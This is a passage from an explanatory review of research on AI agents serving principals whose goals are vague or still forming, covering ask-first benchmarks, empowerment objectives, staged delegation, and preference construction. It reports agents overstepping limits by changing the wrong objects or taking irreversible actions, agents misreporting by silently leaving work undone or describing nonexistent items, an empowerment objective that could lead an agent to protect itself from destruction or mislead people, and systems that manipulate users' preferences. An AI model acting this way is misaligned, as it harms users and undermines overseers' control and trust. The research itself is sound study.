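Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents notice that they need to ask. They took 300 database and programming tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. An agent could recover this information by asking a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. With full information, the four models tested solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks in up to three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved about 39 per cent of the database tasks, and none solved much more than a tenth of the programming tasks.

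Their score for asking penalises both silence and pestering. It combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that were relevant:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, finding four of the five gaps, it has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, so it scores only 14.5 per cent. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked questions covering 23 per cent of the gaps, and just over half of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 59 per cent, but just over a third of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks, though it sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

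An agent often can't tell what to ask until it has looked around. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11 per cent when it had only the task description. Together with the results on timing, this suggests that an agent should look around first, then ask its questions before it changes anything. The agent looking after the house could read the will and the surveyor's report, then ask the woman its questions before it hires a builder.

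Training can improve an agent's judgement about asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped it with programming tasks. But each gap in the benchmark's tasks had to have a single correct answer, so the benchmark doesn't test what a model does when the person it asks has not decided.

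An agent that always asks will look cautious on a test made up entirely of unclear tasks, so *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. An agent must get both tasks right to score, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act scores at most 25 per cent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7 per cent.

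On average, models correctly handled 59.1 per cent of the versions where they should have stopped, compared with 80.6 per cent of those where they should have acted. In about 22 per cent of the runs where they should have stopped, they went ahead. In about 18 per cent, they held back from the critical action but never refused or asked, so the user would not have known why the work was unfinished. Some noticed the problem only after doing the damage. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory instructions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

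### How coding agents respond to vague instructions

Those tests record whether an agent stopped, but they do not separate the kinds of vagueness that make it stop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them using 69 maintenance tasks for software systems, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

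They varied the instruction for each task in three ways. The aim ranged from clear to vague over four levels. So did the target, from the full name of one branch to something like "the old one", which might fit several. The instruction also placed the work either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake would affect other people and be impossible to undo. This produced 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in all. The files, tools and correct action were the same in every version of a task, so any change in what an agent did had to come from the wording.

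Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs it. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini in Codex and OpenCode, and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode. They turned off the prompts that normally ask a user to confirm each action, but an agent could still stop and ask a question. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done something broader or more destructive than necessary.

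When agents acted, they crossed at least one of these boundaries 56 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the combination. They often did not act, so this was 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. A vague target caused the most harm. As the target went from clearest to vaguest, the share of acting agents that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 to 8.6 per cent, and the share that changed the wrong object rose from 9.6 to 75.1 per cent. Making the aim vaguer had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent.

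Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they responded less consistently to a vague aim, as the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code show.

| How the instruction stated the aim | Agent acted | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (clearest) | 60.3% | 30.2% |
| Level 2 | 57.8% | 33.9% |
| Level 3 | 34.2% | 63.1% |
| Level 4 (vaguest) | 42.3% | 49.6% |

At the vaguest level, where the agent had the least idea of what the user wanted, it asked less often and acted more often than at the level before. It still asked more often than when the aim was clear, so it was taking some account of the vagueness.

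The possible damage made little difference to how often agents acted or asked. Across all five combinations, agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared or live ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 42.0 per cent of runs on contained systems and 47.1 per cent on shared or live ones, which Ji and colleagues describe as flat. An agent that followed the value-of-information rule would have asked much more often when a mistake could do more harm.

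Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when they can identify a specific missing fact. If four branches fit the description, the agent can list them and ask which one the user means. A vague aim gives it no such list. From a warning that other people share the system, the agent can infer that a mistake would be serious, but not what information is missing. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it separately.

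It also describes the inherited house. When the woman says "deal with it", the agent knows which house she means, but her aim is very vague and a sale would be impossible to undo. Vague aims and irreversible actions did little to make the agents in the test ask, whereas unclear targets did the most. When the target was clear, those agents could also recover from a vague aim to some extent, because each task had a correct action that they might work out from the files. The woman's agent can't find out whether she wants to keep the house by searching it.

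Ji and colleagues tested three models, two of them small and none the strongest available, so better models may ask more sensibly. But Liu and colleagues found that a task's consequences made similarly little difference to how larger models behaved. Their 17 models correctly refused or asked in 58.5 per cent of cases where the task would have changed something, and in 61.8 per cent of cases where it called only for a report. Ji and colleagues also count only one action per task as correct, although a careful agent might sometimes choose another defensible one.

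How often agents asked also depended on the model and harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7 per cent of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues think a built-in tool for asking the user may explain the difference. They recommend such a tool, along with training that makes agents more cautious about irreversible actions and controls that block dangerous commands whatever the agent decides. Their simplest advice to users is to name the exact target, which the woman has already done.

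### Principals who have no answer

Even well-chosen questions use up attention, and people who are asked too many may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Some of those approvals are no doubt considered, but an agent that asks about everything makes it harder for its principal to notice an important question. Extra questions don't reliably help the agent either. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew, partly because the answers filled the agent's instructions with irrelevant material.

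The more serious difficulty is that some principals don't yet know what they want, so even a good question can't get a true answer from them. If the woman answers with a polite guess, the agent could sell a house she would have kept. The experiments described here do not measure how often people can answer questions about their goals, because the researchers gave every simulated user or task an answer in advance.

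Defenders of asking first can reply that a question may itself prompt a decision. A client may put off thinking about whether to fight or settle until the lawyer calls with an offer and explains what each choice would involve. If the woman would decide during a month's wait with probability *r*, waiting is worth 8*r*. Suppose she has no answer today, but the question makes her think and raises that probability to *s*. Asking and then waiting is worth 8*s* − 1, so the question is worthwhile if *s* exceeds *r* by more than one eighth.

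That requirement seems modest, but the support for it is indirect. The idea of preference construction implies that people can form a preference while comparing options or explaining a choice, and a good question gives them a reason to do both. None of these experiments tests whether a question helps an undecided person in this way. Preference construction is also a reason for caution, because the wording of the question may shape the preference. For example, "Shall I sell the house or renovate it?" leaves out letting it, and might push her towards a choice she would not have reached by herself.

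The agent can reduce this risk by offering "I don't know yet" as an answer and treating it as a reason to wait. It can also ask the woman what it is allowed to do instead of what she wants. She may not know whether she wants to sell, but she can probably say whether the agent may sell without checking with her again.

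## The case for acting only in ways that keep options open

Suppose the woman answers that the agent may not sell without her. It can still heat the house and patch the roof this week, because neither commits her to living there or leaving. On this view, an agent may start before its principal has decided anything, without asking or guessing what she wants, as long as each step leaves her at least as much to choose from later. The cautious form of the rule only forbids steps that close options, while a more ambitious form has the agent look for steps that open them, such as correcting an error in the deeds that would have blocked any sale.

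### Measuring what a person can still bring about

The usual measure of how much a person can still choose is empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, borrowing from communication theory the idea of channel capacity, which is the most information a sender can reliably get through a noisy line. In *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, the signals become actions and the received message becomes what happens afterwards. In symbols,

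empowerment(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*)

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is the person's actions and *S*′ is the later state. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, so the mutual information *I* is how much knowing her actions would reduce uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over every way she might choose among her actions, so empowerment measures what she could do, whether or not she is likely to do it.

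*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that if chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states someone can reach. The woman can keep the house, rent it out or sell it, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Once the agent has completed a sale, she can reach only one of those states, and her empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0.

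The figure falls when the outcome depends partly on chance. If her only options were to keep or sell, and the agent always did as she said, she would have 1 bit. If the agent did the opposite one time in ten, she would have 0.53 bits. If it ignored her and tossed a coin, she would have none, even though both outcomes would still be possible.

The empowerment figure also depends on which states count as different. An agent that ruled out letting and selling but offered her eight colours of paint would leave her with 3 bits, nearly twice what she started with. Kreps's account of flexibility gave no weight to options that nobody would pick, but empowerment counts every option equally.

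Another drawback of the 2005 definition is that the person fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that lets her react as events unfold and counts distinguishable courses of events instead of end states. This better fits someone who will decide after reading the roofers' estimates.

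### From gridworlds to code editors

In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained agents to help people by raising their empowerment. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side and wanted to reach a particular square. The agent could move the blocks but did not know which square the person wanted to reach. Over 100 trials, Du and colleagues compared this agent with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements.

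| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them true | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring agents failed when they placed a block on the person's true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the agent no new information, and both stayed stuck. A principal who hasn't yet formed a goal is in much the same position, because what she comes to want may not be on the agent's list of possible goals. The empowerment agent avoided this problem but took nearly twice as many steps as an agent with a short, correct list.

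In a second experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could not see the landing site. Empowerment takes too long to calculate exactly during a game, so the copilot earned a bonus for reaching states from which ten random continuations ended in widely scattered places. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the bonus.

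*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the calculation practical in larger settings. It uses effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's actual choices affect later states, rather than the largest effect any choices could have. The method learns to predict later states with and without knowing the person's latest action. The agent gets more reward when knowing the action improves the prediction, because this indicates that the action made a difference.

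They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 69 with an agent that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 with the 2020 method. The lead was smaller in two other kitchens (72 against 60 for reward inference, and 8.4 against 6.0). They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward a person gets. Because the proof assumes that people's possible wishes are spread evenly over every state of the world, and one person's wishes are not, it guarantees little for any individual.

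Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) next applied this idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence over the result, so an assistant should write that part and stop where a real choice begins. They trained a model on stretches of code cut off at the point where the probability another model gave the whole stretch fell below a threshold. For their user study they chose a threshold of one sixteenth, which allowed a stretch of up to 26 word fragments if each had a probability of 90 per cent, but only 3 if each had a probability of 50 per cent.

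Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent. The study covered only two short programming problems.

An agent with the same habit would redirect the aunt's post, cancel her newspaper and stop when it reached the estate agent's contract. But it would stop there only because the woman's choice is hard to predict. If it thought she was nearly certain to sell, it would sign. Acting on predictions does little harm in a code editor, where a programmer can delete a bad guess, but elsewhere a predictable step may not be reversible.

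### Counting the goals a person could attain

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed a measure based on goals. They object that channel capacity has no clear connection to getting what one wants, and that it ignores people's mistakes. In their model, a goal is any set of states of the world that a person might like to bring about. For each possible goal *g*, the agent estimates *C*(*g*), the chance that the person would attain it if she tried, reduced for delay. Her power is then

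*I* = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals *g*, of *C*(*g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If the woman could certainly keep, let or sell the house, she would again have log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If an attempt to let it would succeed only half the time, the sum would be 1 + 1 + 0.5², or 2.25, and she would have 1.17 bits. With ζ at 2, four goals, each attainable half the time, count for as much as one certain goal, whereas without the exponent they would count for as much as two.

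The agent needs a model of how the world works and of how a person would pursue each possible goal, but it never estimates which goal its principal has. Heitzig and Potham expect that general statistics about people could supply the range of goals. This approach suits an unformed goal better than an assistance game does, because the formula doesn't require there to be a fact about what the principal wants. Somebody still has to choose the list of goals, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient list could lead the agent into wishful thinking.

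Because the measure allows for mistaken choices, it falls when a person has too many options. The best number of options is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is higher for people who choose more accurately. If β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about six, and the person would pick the option she meant 60 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised ordinary empowerment would keep adding options.

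Some of the other incentives are less welcome. The agent would probably leave its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs made their goals easier to attain. The proposal is mostly theory so far. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presents an earlier version and tests it in a very small simulated world. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go.

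### Grants that widen in stages

A principal can't calculate any of this for a real house, but she can sort jobs by how easily she could undo them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes reversibility and subjectivity among its criteria. Drafting an email is easy to undo, while sending it or deleting a database is not. Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of preference. A subjective job, such as designing a logo, typically needs a person to say what counts as good and to give feedback along the way.

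For routine work that is easy to undo, Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permission. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when a job needed it and only until the job was done, with a person's approval where appropriate. It would also need explicit confirmation before any irreversible act. For the house, the two criteria might produce these grants:

| | Success is a matter of fact | Success is a matter of her taste |
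|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Heating, valuations: standing permission | Draft listing, kitchen drawings: go ahead, then revise after her comments |
| Hard to undo | Replacing a rotten beam: permission for that job alone | Sale, new kitchen: only after she confirms |

Tomašev and colleagues would save confirmation requests for critical or uncertain steps, so that people do not start approving them unread.

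The agent's permissions widen as it earns trust. A new agent might face a spending cap and mandatory oversight, while one with a good record would work with little intervention. A sudden drop in an agent's reputation would automatically cancel its permissions. Agents can game their records by accepting only easy jobs, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate skills.

While a principal is undecided, a good record shouldn't be enough to widen her agent's authority. Fifty well-handled plumbing jobs are evidence that the agent is competent, but not that she wants to sell her house. However good its record is, the agent should get more authority over the sale only when she settles on a goal or deliberately hands over the choice. The framework's safeguard against vague tasks doesn't remove this need. It would split a job that is too subjective to check into smaller ones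 until somebody can verify each result. If an agent splits the sale into a survey, a price and a contract, a lawyer can check all three without finding out whether she should have kept the house.

### When the principal wants to close an option

People often want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that obstructs the decision for that reason. If the woman decides to sell, her three outcomes become one, and an agent that maximised the number of outcomes open to her would have a reason to sabotage the sale, for example by losing the contract.

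The simplest reply is that the rule limits only what the agent does on its own initiative. Once the principal has decided to close an option, closing it is her act, which the agent carries out. Heitzig and Potham reach a similar result from their formula. A completed sale is one of the goals she might have, and she could not achieve it through an agent that always refused to sell, so their agent asks for confirmation and then obeys.

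In the paper's example, a person makes a mistake one time in ten at each step, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 per cent. An agent that obeys her first order gives her 0.89 of the value of getting what she meant. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.964, and asking for two lowers it to 0.958, so the agent asks once. But the agent in the proof commits beforehand to obey after a set number of confirmations. Without that commitment, it could keep finding reasons to wait, because each delay leaves the decision with her for longer.

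Designers could also combine this approach with an assistance game. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to the goals a person seems to have as evidence about them comes in. The agent would begin by protecting all her options and gradually come to favour what she wants. It would then have the same difficulty as the assistance game with people who change their minds, unless its designers also let it forget old evidence.

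### Other people's options

Widening one person's choices can narrow someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. They count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander ends up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

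| What the assistant could do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. Some blocked a corridor or stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and others left a trapped bystander in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. Agents that protect options have this problem, but it was worse for agents that pursued an inferred goal, and clearly worse in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it.

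They then trained an assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

Heitzig and Potham build a stronger protection into their objective. In the simplest version, the agent divides 1 by each person's effective number of attainable goals, adds up the results and tries to keep the total low. Suppose the aunt had a lodger, who can stay or leave. The woman has three options and the lodger two, so the total is 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83. Evicting the lodger might give her a fourth option but would leave him with one, raising the total to 1/4 + 1, or 1.25. Even if the eviction gave her unlimited options, the total would be 1, still above 0.83, so the agent would leave him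 alone. The woman may object that she hired the agent to act for her, but with this objective it gives the lodger's choices the same standing as her own.

### Work left undone

An agent that only preserves options may never finish anything. Du and colleagues found that when they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, keeping the spacecraft stable and easy to steer but never landing it.

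The earlier payoffs for the house give a rough idea of how much this matters. The right action is worth 10 to the woman, and a month's delay lowers that by 2. Suppose that a month of valuations, repairs and drawings adds 1 whatever she decides. If she has probability *r* of deciding in that time, and the agent renovates if she doesn't, preparing first is worth 8*r* + 1. Renovating at once is worth 2, so preparing first is better when *r* exceeds one eighth. Waiting without preparing is better than renovating at once only when *r* exceeds one quarter. But if she never decides and the agent may never go beyond preparation, she gets only the 1 that preparation adds.

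A review date would limit that loss, as it does when a principal withholds authority. Defenders can also point out that preparation may include most of the work. If the agent has already had plans drawn, obtained permits and agreed a price with a builder, a renovation could start the day she says yes. Some of that work would be wasted if she sold, but unused drawings would cost her far less than a new kitchen in a house she no longer wants. The agent could also let the house for a month, or furnish one room so that she could try living there. These steps help less if she has to see finished work before she knows what she wants.

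## Do people know what they want before they see results?

If the principal already knows what they want, the agent should ask them. If a month's thought would settle it, the agent can wait. But if the principal can find out only by seeing results, neither asking nor waiting will work, and the agent has to begin. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied which of these is true of most people.

### Preferences made on the spot

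*The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), reviews evidence against economists' traditional assumption that people choose by consulting a complete ranking of their options. If they did, they would rank two things in the same order whether they were asked to choose between them or to put a price on each. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas.

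Players considered pairs of bets in chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets win 9 chips on average. Each player first chose which bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but put the higher price on the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher.

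Slovic's explanation is that people work out the two answers differently. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but only roughly, so the large prize dominates. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Somebody who keeps to both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the safe bet but prices it at 10 chips and the long shot at 20. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 20, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 10, leaving her with no bet and 10 fewer chips.

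In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result. They tested thirteen possible flaws, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. One remaining objection is that people know which bet they prefer and are merely bad at pricing. A 1990 experiment partly supports this objection, since it traced nearly two thirds of reversals to overpricing of the long shot.

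The same thing happens outside casinos. In one experiment, 67 per cent of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the more expensive programme. The results don't show which method found the true preference.

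Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, at least when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes and careers. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute this to people's limited capacity to process information. Consumers often have no well-defined preference, so they build one using whatever strategy suits the task. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade read work by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff (1991) and others as implying, more radically, that people do not have preferences at all in the economist's sense.

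The evidence doesn't require going that far, because two later groups of researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can arrive at consistent preferences by seeing the results of their choices, which supports letting the agent begin. But the woman will sell her aunt's house only once, so she has no practice rounds to learn from.

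The casino experiment also suggests an easy way to check her answers. The agent could ask whether she would rather keep the house or have $300,000, and a few days later ask for the lowest price she would accept. If she says she would rather keep it but then names $280,000, the agent should treat the matter as undecided.

### Asking, showing and explaining

In June 2026, Saracay and colleagues built these ideas into CoPref, a model of somebody using an AI agent. The user starts out aware of only some of the features they care about. The agent can make them aware of others, but the right way to do it depends on the feature, and the model borrows three categories from the economics of information:

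- **Search features**, such as price or size, need only a question.
- **Experience features** need examples, because people know what they like when they see it.
- **Credence features** need an explanation. Most shoppers cannot choose between viscose and lyocell until somebody tells them the difference.

The woman's budget is a search feature, and the feel of the kitchen is an experience feature. Whether she would mind being a landlord may be a credence feature, since she may not know what a landlord has to do.

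Saracay and colleagues tested the categories on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline, material and shoulder style, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference in 85 per cent of the cases where they asked for examples and 75 per cent of those where they asked for an explanation. Every feature except gender fell into different categories for different people, so an agent cannot work from a fixed list of what to ask and what to show.

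The study is better evidence that people get stuck than that examples help them. It counted any written preference as a success and had no comparison group that was asked the question a second time without seeing examples. People who had just requested an explanation of shoulder styles may also have felt obliged to have a view on them. Since nobody bought or wore a sweater, the study could not show whether the new preferences lasted. Participants were recruited by word of mouth, and most were under 30.

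### How agents serve people who are still deciding

Saracay and colleagues then used the model to build CoShop, a test in which an agent shops for simulated users. It has four stages:

1. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, and may show up to ten items.
2. It searches the catalogue more thoroughly by itself.
3. It writes a report recommending five items.
4. The user picks one, judging only by the features they have become aware of.

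The agent succeeds if the user picks the target, an item a real customer bought or rated highly. There are 100 users each for clothes, films and books.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it had every preference at the start, and 27.6 per cent of the time when users were still forming them. GPT-5.2's results separate the effect of having to ask for preferences from the effect of users not having formed them yet. It succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time when users could state any preference if asked, and 27.7 per cent when they needed examples or explanations to form some of them. With users still forming preferences, the best result in any of the three domains was GPT-5.2's 56 per cent on clothes. No model did better than 20 per cent on books.

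The agents could search well enough, as the 94.3 per cent shows, but they were poor at expanding what users knew. No model left users aware of more than 54 per cent of their preferences on average, and none volunteered technical explanations. The agents showed examples but tended to describe them by features the user had already mentioned. In 35 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's conversations, a user who asked for more detail got nothing new. Claude Haiku 4.5 described items that did not exist in 47 per cent of its conversations. GPT-5.2 ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two turns to start searching, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said.

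Users also missed some targets that the written reports recommended. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65 per cent of the time, but users picked it only 56 per cent of the time, either because the report described it badly or because they didn't yet know what distinguished it from the other four.

Part of this problem looks easy to fix. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, users became aware of 61 per cent of their preferences instead of 44 per cent, and success rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Access to the user's past purchases did not help significantly.

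CoShop probably understates how much a question can achieve. It sorted features into the three categories using statistics on what each customer had bought. As a result, all 100 readers supposedly needed an explanation before they could have a view on the author's name, and shoppers always needed examples to decide whether they wanted a waterproof garment, though most people could answer either question immediately. The test also counts every purchase except the target as a failure, though a shopper might have been just as happy with another sweater. Stronger models have come out since, and they may describe items more fully.

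The shopping agents in *AcCoRD* rarely satisfied preferences that arose only when the agent mentioned the right feature. *AcCoRD* also tested a remedy, which required the agent to declare before each step whether it had any uncertainty worth raising with the user. On these preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at about 0.22 out of 1, while GPT-5.1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. That gain is about four preferences, because the 100 shopping scenarios contain only about 35 of this kind. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 70B, sent more than twice as many messages and finished fewer tasks. The poor results are unsurprising, since an agent listing its doubts about a user will not readily think of a feature the user has never mentioned.

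The benchmark also includes users who want something unavailable, such as a colour that is out of stock, and name a second choice only when the agent reports the problem. In travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.61 on these preferences, slightly below its 0.65 on those triggered by a mention. So an agent may need to tell people what is available before they will say what they would settle for. For example, the woman may insist on a tenant who will keep up her aunt's roses, and reconsider only when she hears that nobody has applied.

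### Learning by trying

The users in CoShop and *AcCoRD* come to recognise preferences that the designers gave them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to learn how much she likes each option by trying it. In each round she asks for an option, the agent provides that option or a different one, and she finds out how much she enjoys it. The agent sees only what she asks for, not how much she enjoys what she gets.

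An agent can serve such a person badly if it assumes she already knows what she wants. Suppose the woman can either spend each weekend at the house or let it to visitors. Letting it is always worth 0.5 to her. A weekend there is worth 1 if it goes well, which happens 80 per cent of the time, and nothing if it doesn't. If rain ruins her first visit, her average for weekends there is zero, so she asks the agent to let the house from then on. An agent that gives her whatever she asks for most often will keep letting it for ever, and she will never find out that she is getting 0.3 less per weekend, on average, than if she stayed there. Chan and colleagues proved that a person and an agent like these can get permanently stuck with the worse option.

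They also proved that the agent can help if the person asks most often for whatever has given her the best average result so far, which is a fairly weak condition. The agent usually gives her what she has requested most often, but it also tries every option now and then, less often over time. She gets a fair sample of each option, and the share of poor choices shrinks towards zero.

The agent also has to be able to learn from her requests. If there are *N* options and the agent picks a wrong one at most a fraction *f* of the time, her requests must carry at least

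(1 − *f*) × log₂ *N* − 1 bits

of information about which option is best. With four options and an error rate of one in ten, that is 0.8 bits, or slightly less than a clear yes or no. This is a minimum, so meeting it does not guarantee success.

So somebody who chooses well alone may be harder to help than somebody who chooses badly. For example, a person might repeat any option she enjoyed and switch at random after any she didn't. Alone, she never stops making poor choices. But the agent can infer from each request whether she liked the last option, so it can do as well as if it observed her enjoyment directly. Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner over 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table gives the change in total reward when a trained agent helped.

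| How the person chooses | Agent knows how she learns | Agent assumes she already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what she enjoyed, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the first person fell 3.5 short of always having the best option, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. Across twelve strategies, people whose early choices revealed more about the best option did better with help (a correlation of 0.82). The agent could have simply obeyed the nearly optimal learner, so the small harm it did her reflects imperfect training.

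When the agent had to choose in each round between acting and watching, it settled on trying options on the person's behalf first, then watching her choose, and finally providing what she seemed to like best. For the house, that would mean showing the woman several possibilities before asking her to decide, and her blunt dislike of one drawing would be more useful than polite interest in all of them.

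Chan and colleagues used simple rules in place of real people, and in their model no trial affects the next, which is roughly true of a weekend at the house but not of a sale. Their agent is also allowed to replace the person's request with a different one. A real agent would be overreaching if it booked the woman in for the weekend after she had told it to find visitors, although it could suggest a second visit.

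### Helping a preference form or steering it

Whoever picks the examples affects what the person comes to want. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's point that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor cannot just inform them and leave the choice to them. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accepted that people who survey the public about nature help form the preferences they record, and compared them to architects rather than archaeologists. An agent in this role could steer the person toward preferences that suit the agent, and may have a reason to do so.

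*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an AI system can have a reason to change what a person wants. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing scores −100 by his wishes at the time, but it makes him enjoy them, so each later showing scores +100. Over three or more rounds the total is positive, so if the system aims to satisfy Bob's wishes as they stand at each moment, its best plan is to convert him.

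This is a problem if the agent begins work and the principal judges the result, because the agent can gain by changing what she wants, as with the brochure of restored kitchens. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models has a similar flaw, because people rate answers after reading them, which rewards flattery and hiding information. They compare eight ways to decide whose wishes an agent should serve, and find a weakness in each.

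| What the agent serves | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | It gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| Their wishes at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their wishes at the start | It can hold them to a view they would have outgrown |
| The wishes they would have had without it | It cannot help them improve on those, and may still steer them |
| Their wishes at each moment, provided it does not change how those develop | It can do very little |
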